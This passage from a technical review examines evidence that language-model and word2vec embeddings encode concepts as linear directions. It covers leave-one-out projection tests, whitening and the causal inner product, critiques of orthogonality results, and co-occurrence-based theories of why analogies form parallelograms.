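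In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the leave-one-out projection to new word pairs and to three new models, Qwen3-4B (2025), Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. They again used random word pairs for comparison. They compared every pair of eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, which gave 28 concepts, and added three concepts from BATS. Translations came from a bilingual dictionary for English, German, French and Spanish, and from Google Translate for the other four languages.

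In Qwen3-4B, the random differences had an average projection near zero, while the translation pairs mostly had higher projections. The separation was clean for male→female and partial for most of the language pairs. It was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish, though still better than chance. One likely reason is that related languages spell many short words the same way, and a token shared by two languages has only one vector. The 28 language concepts overlap even more than those in the first study, because seven differences are enough to determine the relative positions of eight languages.

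These results make it unlikely that the finding is specific to LLaMA-2. However, they cover a narrow range of concepts, and the four models in the projection test all have four to eight billion parameters. The measurement requires the unembedding table, so outside researchers cannot repeat it on models whose developers keep the weights private.

Liu and colleagues studied models up to the LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, but they regarded parallel offsets as already established and did not test for them. For each concept, they compared the difference between the word pairs' context vectors with the weights of a linear classifier. Each classifier's weights aligned much more closely with the difference for its own concept than with those for other concepts. Much of this agreement was to be expected, because in the main experiment the differences and the classifiers came from the same word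 pairs. The result also concerns context vectors rather than the unembeddings with which the model takes their dot product.

### Ambiguous pairs and longer words

A single word pair can illustrate several concepts at once. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that king and queen differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of card rank, since pairs like man and woman do not differ in it, but it does not remove a difference that recurs throughout the list. For many of the concepts, the second word is usually longer and less common than the first, as in able and unable.

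Nguyen and Leng also object that many concepts have no word pairs. For example, the sentence "the earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token makes it untrue. They replace the unembedding offsets with differences between the model's internal vectors for contrasting prompts, which can express a concept such as truthfulness. This makes the method more flexible, but the differences are no longer directly linked to the odds between two words. In their survey, Lee and colleagues note a related limit, which is that the definition applies only to the final layer, because the unembedding vectors multiply that layer's output. In several of the studies they review, linear probes for political views, truthfulness and similar properties worked best in the middle layers.

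*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) proposes representing a word of several tokens as a matrix whose columns are the tokens' unembedding vectors, in order. Averaging the vectors would lose the order, so "admit" and "mitad" (Spanish for "half"), which both consist of the tokens "ad" and "mit", would look the same. The extension greatly enlarges the usable vocabulary, because in most language models fewer than 1% of the entries in the paper's multilingual dictionary are single tokens.

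They call such a matrix a frame if its columns are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. They found that over 99% of the words meet this condition. The condition is weak because a handful of vectors with thousands of entries each will almost always be independent. The result therefore supports the use of frames but not the idea that concepts are directions.

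Valois and colleagues represent a concept by averaging the words that express it, without using pairs. To relate this to the earlier definition, they split the average offset into two sums, one for each value of the concept. The direction from male to female is proportional to the average female word minus the average male word. The same rearrangement applies to the experiment on LLaMA-2, so the concept's direction there also doesn't depend on how the words are paired, as in 3CosAvg.

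### Differences from the completion test

The LLaMA-2 experiment avoids several faults of the test that made word2vec famous.

| | Completion test | Held-out projection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | one example pair | all other pairs of the concept |
| What counts as success | the expected word ranks first | the omitted offset projects further than random ones |
| Words in the question | excluded from the answers | no effect, as there is no search |
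| Third word close to the answer | raises the score | shortens the offset |
| Word pairs | Google set, BATS | BATS for 18 of 27 concepts |

The most damaging criticism of the completion test, that it rewards closeness between the third word and the answer, does not apply to projections. If dog and dogs have nearly the same vector, their offset is short, and its projection onto any direction is small. The banana example, in which an offset pointing the wrong way still led to the right answer, would produce a negative projection and count against the concept. Input exclusion cannot affect the result either, because the method never searches the vocabulary.

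The projection test is also easier in one respect. A projection only has to be larger than those of random pairs, whereas completing an analogy requires the computed point to be closer to the right word than to thousands of others. A concept can therefore pass the projection test even if its offsets share only one weak component. The two tests use many of the same word pairs, so they share the strengths and gaps of BATS, including its many regular inflections.

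### Random pairs as a control

Random pairs are a weak control for the claim about parallel offsets. The two tokens in a random pair can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, including punctuation, word fragments, programming code and foreign scripts, whereas a concept's pairs always go from one group of words to another. In static vectors, that difference was enough to make even mismatched pairs have offsets that point in similar directions. Fruits paired with verbs at random, such as (apple, sing) and (pear, run), could therefore pass the test even though no shared relation links the fruits to the verbs.

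Projections also don't capture everything that shuffling changes. The average projection onto a fixed direction depends only on the average offset, which is the same for correct and shuffled pairs. For example, let France be (0, 1), Japan (0, −1), Paris (3, 1) and Tokyo (3, −1). With the correct pairs, both offsets are (3, 0). With the shuffled pairs, the offset from France to Tokyo is (3, −2) and the offset from Japan to Paris is (3, 2). The average offset is (3, 0) in both cases, and all four offsets have a projection of 3 onto it. But the cosine between the two offsets is 1 for the correct pairs and 0.38 for the shuffled pairs.

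In the actual experiment, the direction changes slightly from pair to pair because each pair is left out of the average used to test it. Mismatching the words would therefore lower the projections somewhat. One mismatched offset would end at Tokyo while another started from Japan, so whatever the two words share would have opposite signs in the two offsets. This effect shrinks as the number of pairs grows, so the centre of the histogram would hardly move for the longer lists.

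How much this matters depends on the concept. For English→French, the difference between the two groups of words is arguably the concept itself, so it may be enough to find that French words as a group lie in a certain direction from English ones. For country→capital, a group difference shows only that capitals differ from countries. It does not show that the vectors connect France with Paris, and static vectors mostly did not make such connections. The male-female case lies in between. A direction from male words to female words may well exist, but the claim that queen minus king is parallel to woman minus man is about particular pairs.

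The appropriate control is the pairing consistency score from *Analogies minus analogy test*, which compares the cosines of correct pairs with those of pairs shuffled within the concept. Park and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Marinov and colleagues do not report this comparison, and no published study appears to have made it for the unembedding vectors of LLaMA-2 or a later model. The only known result for unembeddings is for GPT-2. Scores for newer models with whitened vectors could be considerably higher, since GPT-2 is smaller and its score was measured with ordinary cosines.

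The control would be easy to run because it needs only the unembedding table and the existing word lists. It would be most informative for concepts with many pairs, such as plurals and translations. The pronoun→possessive list has only four pairs, so there are only nine ways to match every word with a wrong partner, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

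## Whether independent concepts are orthogonal

A language model's predictions do not determine the angles between its unembedding vectors. To see why, choose any invertible matrix *A* and any fixed vector *β*, and replace all the vectors as Park and colleagues do:

γ(y) → A γ(y) + β and λ(x) → A⁻ᵀ λ(x)

Here A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of *A*. The score of token *y* becomes

(A⁻ᵀ λ(x)) · (A γ(y) + β) = λ(x) · γ(y) + (A⁻ᵀ λ(x)) · β

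The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so the old and new vectors fit the text equally well.

But the angles can change completely. Suppose the offset from king to queen is (3, 1), the offset from man to woman is (3, −1), and the context vector is (2, 1). We can then multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by some factor and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by the same factor.

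| Factor | King to queen | Man to woman | Context vector | Log-odds of the two pairs | Cosine of the offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | 7 and 5 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (6, 1) | 7 and 5 | 0 |
| 1/9 | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | (18, 1) | 7 and 5 | −0.8 |

Exactly parallel offsets stay parallel under any such change, because *A* turns αv into α(Av), and the ratio of their lengths stays the same. Equal offsets stay equal, so an exact parallelogram remains one. But other angles can change, including the angle between two concepts. This can change the offset concentration and pairing consistency scores, as well as which word is nearest to b − a + c in a completion test.

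Skip-gram has the same freedom, since multiplying its output vectors by *A* and its input vectors by A⁻ᵀ leaves every prediction unchanged. An analogy score based on cosines therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of vectors training reached. The starting values and the training method influence the angles in a trained model, so the angles are not arbitrary, but one still needs a reason to treat them as meaningful. One can instead measure how strongly the log-odds of queen over king correlate with those of woman over man across many texts. This avoids the problem because it requires only the model's probabilities.

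### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues chose how to measure angles based on what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English to both at once. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal, meaning at right angles.

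If uᵀ M v is a causal inner product, multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by *M* also gives the direction that, when added to a context vector, changes that concept alone.

Finding *M* directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead derive a formula for it under several assumptions. A causal inner product must exist. There must be as many mutually separable concepts as the model has dimensions (4,096 for LLaMA-2), and their directions must be linearly independent. For a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the measured values of two separable concepts must also be uncorrelated. Learning that a random token is French, for example, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The draw is uniform, so an obscure word fragment is as likely to be drawn as "the".

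Let the columns of a matrix *G* be the concept directions, scaled to length one under the causal inner product. The assumptions then give

M⁻¹ = G Gᵀ and Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = D

where *D* is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The theory doesn't determine these entries. Park and colleagues set them all to one, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the whitening formula behind their projections. They say that they have no principle for preferring this choice.

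Setting *D* to the identity assumes that the vocabulary varies equally along every concept's direction. Other values would stretch the concept axes without tilting them, so separable concepts would stay orthogonal but other angles would change. For example, if two offsets are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first axis is the concept they share, their cosine is 0.5. Stretching that axis by a factor of three gives (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.9. So even if all the assumptions hold, the theory does not determine how parallel the offsets of one concept are.

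Whitening does solve the original problem. Changing coordinates turns the covariance matrix into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ and an offset *u* into Au, so

(Au)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Whitened cosines are therefore the same in every equivalent set of vectors. Weighting the tokens differently, for example by how often they occur in text, would preserve this property but change the angles.

### The heat maps

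Park and colleagues computed the absolute value of the causal inner product for each pair of their 27 concept directions and plotted the results as a heat map. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal. Most of the exceptions were between related concepts, such as the ten verb-form concepts or the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with three of the language pairs, which they attribute to differences in capitalisation rules, such as German capitalising all nouns.

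Ordinary cosines gave similar results in LLaMA-2, which Park and colleagues call surprising. They still judge the causal inner product clearly better, for two reasons. Frequent→infrequent had high ordinary cosines with many concepts that should be separable from it, and whitening greatly reduced these values. Whitening also revealed an overlap between English→French and the other two pairs that involve French, but not between English→French and German→Spanish.

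The second pattern would also arise from four unrelated language vectors. Let *E*, *F*, *G* and *S* be the average vectors of the English, French, German and Spanish words, and suppose they are orthogonal and equally long. Then

(F − E) · (G − F) = −‖F‖² and (F − E) · (S − G) = 0

The first pair of directions has a cosine of −0.5, and the second pair has a cosine of zero. The first pair overlaps because French appears in both differences. Concepts such as accept→accepts and accept→accepting also overlap because they share the word "accept".

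In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected the meanings of the concepts, but ordinary cosines did not. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma ties its weights. In a tied model, changing coordinates would also alter the input embeddings, so the first layer would have to compensate.

They also checked the assumption of uncorrelated concepts by plotting the values of two concepts for every token. Male→female and English→French were uncorrelated, while two verb concepts were correlated. This adds no independent evidence, though. With λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄ for each concept, the covariance of the two values is

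λ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ) λ̄_Z = γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z

The right-hand side is the causal inner product that the heat map already displays.

### Categories inside categories

A category such as "mammal" has no natural opposite, so word pairs cannot define it. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) gave each category a vector ℓ with a definite length. Ideally, after whitening, every word in the category has the same positive dot product with ℓ, and every other word has a dot product of zero. For example, "cat" and "dog" would have the same dot product with the vector for "animal".

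If one category lies inside another, the theory predicts that

ℓ_parent ⊥ (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent)

where ⊥ means "is orthogonal to". The reasoning is that making animals more likely as the next word should not change the odds of mammals against birds.

To test this, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words into nested categories. They took 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. They estimated each vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words lie close together and far from other words. The predicted cosines for the nouns were close to zero only after whitening. Results for the verbs, and for LLaMA-3-8B, were similar.

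### Nonsense categories and untrained vectors

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that whitening a high-dimensional space makes "almost everything almost orthogonal". They ran the published code on two new sets of words. One contained emotion words grouped under headings such as joy, sadness and anger, and the other had five nonsense categories, each containing about 100 unrelated words such as toaster, penguin, jelly and submarine. In another test, they kept the original animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one.

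All of these plots resembled the originals. The supposedly related vectors were nearly at right angles, and the nonsense categories formed the corners of a regular shape just as the animal categories had. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the results are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimensionality.

They illustrate the argument with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in a six-dimensional space. Whitening makes all six vectors orthogonal, whatever they were before. Now invent a category "blegg" containing *a*, *b* and *c*, with a subcategory "lant" containing only *a*. On the first three axes, the vector for blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the vector for lant is (1, 0, 0). Their difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its dot product with the blegg vector is

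2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0

The prediction for nested categories therefore holds exactly, although the categories mean nothing.

Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its unembedding vectors cannot all be orthogonal. But the cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B and 0.016 for LLaMA-2. Cosines this small look like zero on a heat map whose colours run up to 1.

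Whitening also brings an uneven space closer to this limit. If random vectors have variances v₁, v₂ and so on along perpendicular axes, their typical cosine is about

√(Σ vᵢ²) / Σ vᵢ

Suppose ten of 2,048 axes have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. The typical cosine is then about 0.11, because the ten high-variance axes dominate, and whitening lowers it to 0.022. Improved orthogonality after whitening is therefore weak evidence that the new angles reflect meaning.

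The nonsense words also form neat clusters because the plots use the same words to set the axes and to display the result. After whitening, a random token's projection onto a fixed direction has a standard deviation of one. But if the direction is the average of 100 random tokens in 2,048 dimensions, each of those 100 tokens has a projection of about √(2048/100), or 4.5, which is enough to form a clear cluster. A reader of the critique pointed out that both the original animal plots and the nonsense plots have this problem.

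### Park's reply and the new controls

Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied on LessWrong. He agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to a new version of the hierarchy paper that includes them. He also calculated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions. Joy and sadness are therefore not orthogonal in Gemma.

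A positive value for opposites makes sense because both lists contain emotion words, though Golechha and colleagues had expected a negative one. They also worried that opposites at right angles would make it impossible to steer a model both ways, but one can still do so by adding or subtracting the difference between the joy and sadness vectors.

The table lists the new controls for the cosine between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent. Shuffling assigns the unembedding vectors to the wrong tokens. The last column gives a rough calculation in which each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

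| Test | Cosine found | Expected for random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, true parent | near 0 | – |
| Real vectors, random category as parent | far below 0 | −0.71 |
| Shuffled vectors, all words | near 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples | about −0.2 | −0.16 to −0.24 |
| Real vectors, separate 70% samples | near 0 | – |

The random-parent control proves little because, if a child vector and a random parent vector are orthogonal and equally long, the child minus the parent has a cosine of −1/√2 with the parent. Lee and colleagues make this objection in their survey and call the contrast largely trivial.

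The shuffled result in the third row supports the critics. Park and colleagues show that it follows from the child's words all belonging to the parent. If the parent has *N* words with orthogonal vectors of squared length *d*, then the dot product of the child's average with the parent's average and the squared length of the parent's average are both *d/N*. The child's average minus the parent's average is therefore orthogonal to the parent's average for any nested word lists.

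Estimating each category from its own random 70% of words breaks this relation. The smaller sample raises the squared length of the parent's average to d/(0.7N), while its expected dot product with the child's average remains d/N. The cosine therefore becomes negative, and it matches the value in the table if the child has a quarter to a half of the parent's words. With the real vectors, the cosine stays near zero, which suggests that a real category's vector consists mostly of something its words share rather than sampling noise.

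This shows that the categories are real but is weaker evidence for orthogonality. If subcategories divide up all of a parent's words and each vector is an average, the values of (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) · ℓ_parent, weighted by subcategory size, always add up to zero, so only their spread around zero can be informative. The published vectors are not exact averages, but the authors describe them as similar.

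Another result in the hierarchy paper holds up better. For each category, Park and colleagues estimated the vector from 70% of the words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members were close to 1 on average, but close to 0 with shuffled vectors. Chance and whitening do not produce this difference, because a direction fitted to random words would not be expected to fit new ones.

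In a further test, adding the plant→animal direction to the context vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average and changed those of reptiles over mammals by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. But after whitening, adding any unrelated direction of length one would also leave the average reptile–mammal change near zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The 5.1 increase was measured on the same words that determined the direction, and two nonsense categories of 100 words each would give an increase of about 6.4 under these conditions. Neither result therefore establishes whether independent concepts are orthogonal.

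### Whether chance also explains parallel offsets

Right angles between concept directions are weak evidence of structure, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. High dimensionality also makes parallel offsets more convincing, since chance would rarely make many offsets point in similar directions. For LLaMA-2, a cosine of 0.1 between two offsets is more than six standard deviations from zero.

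Whitening does not create parallel offsets out of random vectors either. In the six-token example, whitening makes all the vectors orthogonal to each other, so the offsets b − a and d − c have a cosine of exactly zero. Any parallel offsets that existed before would disappear. With more tokens than dimensions, the effect is less extreme, but offsets between random vectors still have an average cosine of zero after whitening if they share no words. So an untrained unembedding matrix, which reproduced the critics' orthogonality plots, should fail the leave-one-out projection test.

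Park and colleagues also measured their random word pairs with the same inner product as their real ones, so whitening alone cannot explain why the real pairs projected further. The critique by Golechha and colleagues does not undermine that finding. However, the offsets may still reflect only a difference between two groups of words.

### Later tests of whitening

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether whitening helps transfer a concept direction from one language to another. For 17 models and four language pairs, they fitted a rotation between the two languages' vectors, with and without whitening, and checked how closely the transferred direction matched the one in the target language.

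Whitening gave a better match in 50.3% of the 68 combinations. Acharya and colleagues then replaced the covariance matrix with one that had the same variances along random directions, and this version gave a better match 51.0% of the time. The average gain in cosine was about 0.001 in both cases. They conclude that the specific directions of the covariance matrix do not measurably help.

The result counts against whitening as a practical tool for this task. It has a weakness as a test of the causal inner product, because the concept directions came from the model's hidden activations. If *A* is Cov(γ)^(−1/2), which whitens the unembedding vectors, the matching change on the context side is Cov(γ)^(1/2). Acharya and colleagues appear to have used the inverse square root on the context side as well.

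Another of their findings fits the causal inner product better. Unembedding offsets for the 27 concepts lay mostly along directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot, while concept directions from the hidden activations lay mostly along directions in which it varies little. One would expect such a difference from the formula λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄. Suppose the variances along two axes are 9 and 1. An unembedding direction of (3, 1) has 90% of its squared length on the first axis. The corresponding context direction is (1/3, 1), which has only 10% of its squared length on that axis. The agreement is only qualitative, and some of the activation results come from earlier layers, which the theory does not cover.

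*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that in word2vec vectors for WordNet categories, the first principal components separate broad groups and later ones separate finer groups. The same pattern appears in language models. The paper derives this pattern from how often words occur near one another, and concludes that the hierarchical structure is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

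## Why co-occurrence statistics produce linear analogies

Word2vec learns only from how often words occur near one another, so any parallelogram in its vectors must come from those counts. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling learns from them.

Take a word *w* and a possible neighbour *c*, and let *x* be the dot product of their vectors. The text contains *N* true pairs of these two words, and the training procedure adds *R* random ones. The model turns *x* into a probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that a pair is a true one. It does best when this probability matches the actual share of true pairs:

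σ(x) = N / (N + R), which gives x = log(N / R)

With *k* random words for every true neighbour, *R* is *k* times the number of pairs that chance predicts. The best dot product is therefore

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

Suppose that "king" and "throne" would co-occur twice by chance but co-occur eight times in the text, and that *k* is 5. Then *R* is 10, the PMI is log 4 = 1.39, and the best dot product is log 0.8 = −0.22.

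If this holds for every pair of words, multiplying the table of word vectors by the table of neighbour vectors gives the full table of PMI values, each lowered by log *k*. Writing a table as the product of two smaller ones is called matrix factorisation. Word2vec factorises the PMI table without building it. This helps explain why the sparse count vectors, which list PMI values directly, completed about as many analogies as the neural vectors. GloVe is a similar method that fits log co-occurrence counts.

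### The ratio condition

The PMI of a word *w* and a neighbour χ can also be written as log p(χ | w) − log p(χ), where p(χ | w) is the share of *w*'s neighbours that are χ. When one word's row in the PMI table is subtracted from another's, the second term cancels:

PMI(queen, χ) − PMI(king, χ) = log [p(χ | queen) / p(χ | king)]

The shift by log *k* cancels too, as does anything else that depends only on χ. Now suppose that for every word χ in the vocabulary

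p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) = p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

Then the offset from king to queen equals the offset from man to woman in every column, and the four PMI rows form an exact parallelogram. Lee credits this reasoning to Levy and Goldberg and to the GloVe paper. Most words, such as "sleep" and "food", should have a ratio near 1 for both pairs, while words such as "dress" and "he" should have ratios that differ from 1 in the same way for both pairs. The invented numbers below, given per million neighbours, satisfy the condition exactly.

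| Neighbour | man | woman | king | queen | woman ÷ man | queen ÷ king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleep | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| throne | 2 | 2 | 300 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| dress | 20 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| he | 6,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In PMI, both offsets are (0, 0, 1.10, −1.10). The logarithm is needed for them to match, since the raw number for "he" drops by 4,000 from man to woman but only 3,000 from king to queen.

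The condition restates the parallelogram in terms of text, so it does not yet explain why real words should satisfy it. It is also strict, because it makes the offsets equal. If the offsets were parallel but differed in length, one ratio would be a fixed power of the other.

### What compression loses

The PMI table has one column for every word in the vocabulary. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, points out that the table's rows typically span as many dimensions as there are words, more than 100,000, while word vectors have 100 to 1,000 dimensions. Word2vec can therefore only approximate the PMI values.

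If the same linear function maps every word's PMI row to its word vector, any exact parallelogram among the rows also holds among the vectors, because linear functions preserve sums and differences. Least-squares compression works this way, but word2vec doesn't, because its objective weights frequent pairs more heavily and applies a nonlinear function to the dot products.

Fournier and Dunbar measured how far word2vec vectors depart from a linear compression of PMI. They trained 500-dimensional vectors on text8, a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia, with settings chosen to stay close to a direct factorisation. For the 10,000 most frequent words, the correlation between a word's actual vector and its linearly compressed PMI row averaged 0.64. For "king" it was 0.83, one of the highest values. Linear compression therefore approximates some word vectors fairly well, but many only roughly.

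Compression can also create parallelograms. If four PMI rows deviate from a parallelogram only along directions that the compression discards, their short vectors will form an exact one. Allen and Hospedales note this possibility in *Analogies Explained* (2019). A successful analogy in 300 dimensions therefore doesn't prove that the ratio condition holds in the text.

### A random walk through topics

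*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora et al., 2016) offers a theory of why short vectors work. In its model, a topic vector drifts slowly through a space as a text is written, and each step adds a word *w* with probability proportional to exp(topic · v_w). Words whose vectors point in similar directions therefore tend to appear close together. According to Lee's summary, the model implies that the PMI of two words is approximately proportional to the dot product of their short vectors.

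The second ingredient is isotropy, meaning that the word vectors spread out about equally in all directions. To see what it contributes, let *e* be the error v_b − v_a + v_c − v_d of an analogy among the short vectors. The two log ratios for a neighbour χ then differ by e · v_χ, up to a constant factor. Adding up the squares of these differences over a vocabulary of *n* words gives

Σ (e · v_χ)² = eᵀ (Σ v_χ v_χᵀ) e ≈ n ‖e‖²

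where the last step uses isotropy. The word that best satisfies the ratio condition over the whole vocabulary is then also the one nearest to the computed point in the short vectors.

This explains how an approximate parallelogram can remain after compression, but the theory assumes the ratio condition without explaining it. Its other assumptions fit real text poorly. It assumes isotropic vectors, which would make the PMI table vary equally along all its main directions, but *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) found that the amount of variation differs widely between directions. The theory also uses the same vector for a word whether it is the main word or a neighbour. A word's PMI with itself would then be a squared length, which cannot be negative, but Allen reports that some of these values are negative in typical text.

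### Equal distances

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, based their explanation on distances between words. They defined a new statistic, the co-occurrence-shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y)² / (p(x) p(y))]

Two of their assumptions link it to geometry. One is that each word's neighbour vector is λ times its word vector. The other is that a word occurs near itself with probability αp(x), where α is the same for all words. Ignoring the shift, which cancels, these give

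λ‖x − y‖² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y) = 2 log α − csPMI(x, y)

Word pairs with the same csPMI are therefore equally far apart. If king and queen have the same csPMI as man and woman, and man and king have the same csPMI as woman and queen, then the four word vectors form a quadrilateral whose opposite sides are equally long.

The theory also assumes that the four words' rows in the factorised table lie in one plane, because otherwise opposite sides can be equal in length without being parallel. For example, if you fold a paper parallelogram along its diagonal, its opposite sides keep their lengths but stop being parallel.

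Allen, whose own theory competes with this one, objects that four rows in so many dimensions have no obvious reason to lie in a plane, and that why they do is much of what needs explaining. He adds that the theory requires as many dimensions as the PMI table has, which is more than any practical word vectors have. The theory also implies that every word, once it has occurred, is equally likely to occur again nearby, whether it is "the" or "volcano". It mostly replaces one unexplained regularity with several others, though it does lead to a testable formula for distances.

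### Paraphrases and the 2021 test

Allen and Hospedales based their theory on paraphrase. They count two sets of words as paraphrases if the same words tend to appear around both. For example, "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words around "king" resemble those found where "man" and "royal" occur together. The analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen" holds if adding and removing the same words turns "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen", which means that {queen, man} must paraphrase {king, woman}.

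They then split the error of the parallelogram into parts. For each neighbour χ,

PMI(queen, χ) − PMI(king, χ) + PMI(man, χ) − PMI(woman, χ) = ρ(χ) + D(king, woman; χ) − D(queen, man; χ)

The first part is the paraphrase error,

ρ(χ) = log [p(χ | queen, man) / p(χ | king, woman)]

The dependence term *D* measures how much the effect of seeing both words together on χ differs from the sum of their separate effects. The paper splits each *D* into two further terms. It argues that the paraphrase error is small for a true analogy and that the two *D* terms tend to cancel.

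The equation makes no assumptions about how word vectors are distributed in space. It applies to PMI rows, and also to compressed vectors if the compression approximately preserves sums. But it is an identity that holds for any four words, even unrelated ones, so the explanation depends entirely on the claim that the errors are small for real analogies.

Fournier and Dunbar tested that claim on text8. They formed two-word sets such as {king, woman} from the BATS analogies and found that only 16% of the sets ever had both words within the same five-word window. The paraphrase error is undefined for the rest. Allen and Hospedales had anticipated missing counts and limited their theory to texts and windows large enough to avoid them. Fournier and Dunbar reply that vectors trained with the same five-word window still completed BATS analogies about as well as expected.

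Where they could calculate the errors, they took all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most frequent words and ranked them by how closely they paraphrased one side of each analogy. If the theory were right, the other side should rank near the top. Its average rank was in the millions for 29 of the 30 relations and about 727,000 for the other. The paraphrase error was smaller than the combined dependence terms in every relation, but those terms did not cancel. In one of the inflectional relations, the paraphrase error had a length of 177, the combined dependence terms 1,006 and the total 1,032.

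The test is less precise than it appears from these figures. When a neighbour occurs with one pair of words but never with the other, the ratio inside the logarithm is zero or infinite. Fournier and Dunbar replaced zero with 10⁻¹⁵, so each such neighbour contributes an error of about 34.5, and about 26 of them are enough to produce an error of 177. Much of what they measured may therefore be missing data. Allen later acknowledged this problem with calculating the terms, which depend on how often three words occur together. He also argued that we should expect analogies to deviate from a perfect parallelogram because the required independence rarely holds.

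The paraphrase explanation has a more basic problem that better data would not fix. Probabilities involving three words appear in both the paraphrase error and the dependence terms, with opposite signs, so they cancel in the total. They must cancel because word2vec trains only on pairs of words. Two texts with the same pair counts would give the same vectors, no matter how often {king, woman} occurred near a third word. Paraphrase may describe some analogies, but it is hard to see how it could cause the parallelogram.

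### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues instead derive the ratio condition from an assumption about word meanings. They represent each word as a list of *d* attributes, such as royal or not royal and female or male, each with the value +1 or −1. In the simplest version, every combination of values corresponds to a word, so the vocabulary has 2ᵈ words at the corners of a *d*-dimensional cube. They note that Rumelhart and Abrahamson mentioned this geometry in 1973.

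The central assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. Write M(i, j) for the number of times more often words *i* and *j* occur together than chance predicts, so that PMI is log *M*. Then *M* is a product with one factor for each attribute:

M(i, j) = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_d

If both values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s when the two words share the value and 1 − s when they don't. The strength *s* lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from one attribute to another. (The model also allows one value to be rarer than the other.)

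The ratio condition follows because king and queen differ only in the gender factor, and man and woman differ in that factor in the same way. The royalty factor is the same in the numerator and denominator of each ratio, so it cancels.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In the equal-frequency case, each attribute contributes a constant plus a multiple of αᵢαⱼ, the product of the two words' values:

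PMI(i, j) = δ + γ₁αᵢ⁽¹⁾αⱼ⁽¹⁾ + … + γ_d αᵢ⁽ᵈ⁾αⱼ⁽ᵈ⁾

The PMI row for word *i* is therefore an affine function of the word's attributes, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of them. Factorising the table gives each word a vector that is also affine in its attributes, so each attribute adds or subtracts its own fixed direction. Changing from male to female then moves every word by the same step, which makes the parallelogram exact for any strengths. The vectors need at most d + 1 dimensions, however large the vocabulary.

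Factorising *M* itself does not work as well. Multiplying out the factors gives a constant, a term for each attribute, and a term for every combination of attributes, such as royalty times gender. With eight attributes, there are 28 combinations of two and 56 of three. Each combination adds a coordinate to the word vectors, and with these extra coordinates the four words in an analogy no longer form a parallelogram.

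### The four-word case

With two attributes, the model has just four words. Let the strength be 0.64 for royalty and 0.25 for gender. Man and king then share their gender but not their royalty, so M = (1 − 0.64)(1 + 0.25) = 0.45. The full table is:

| *M* | man | woman | king | queen |
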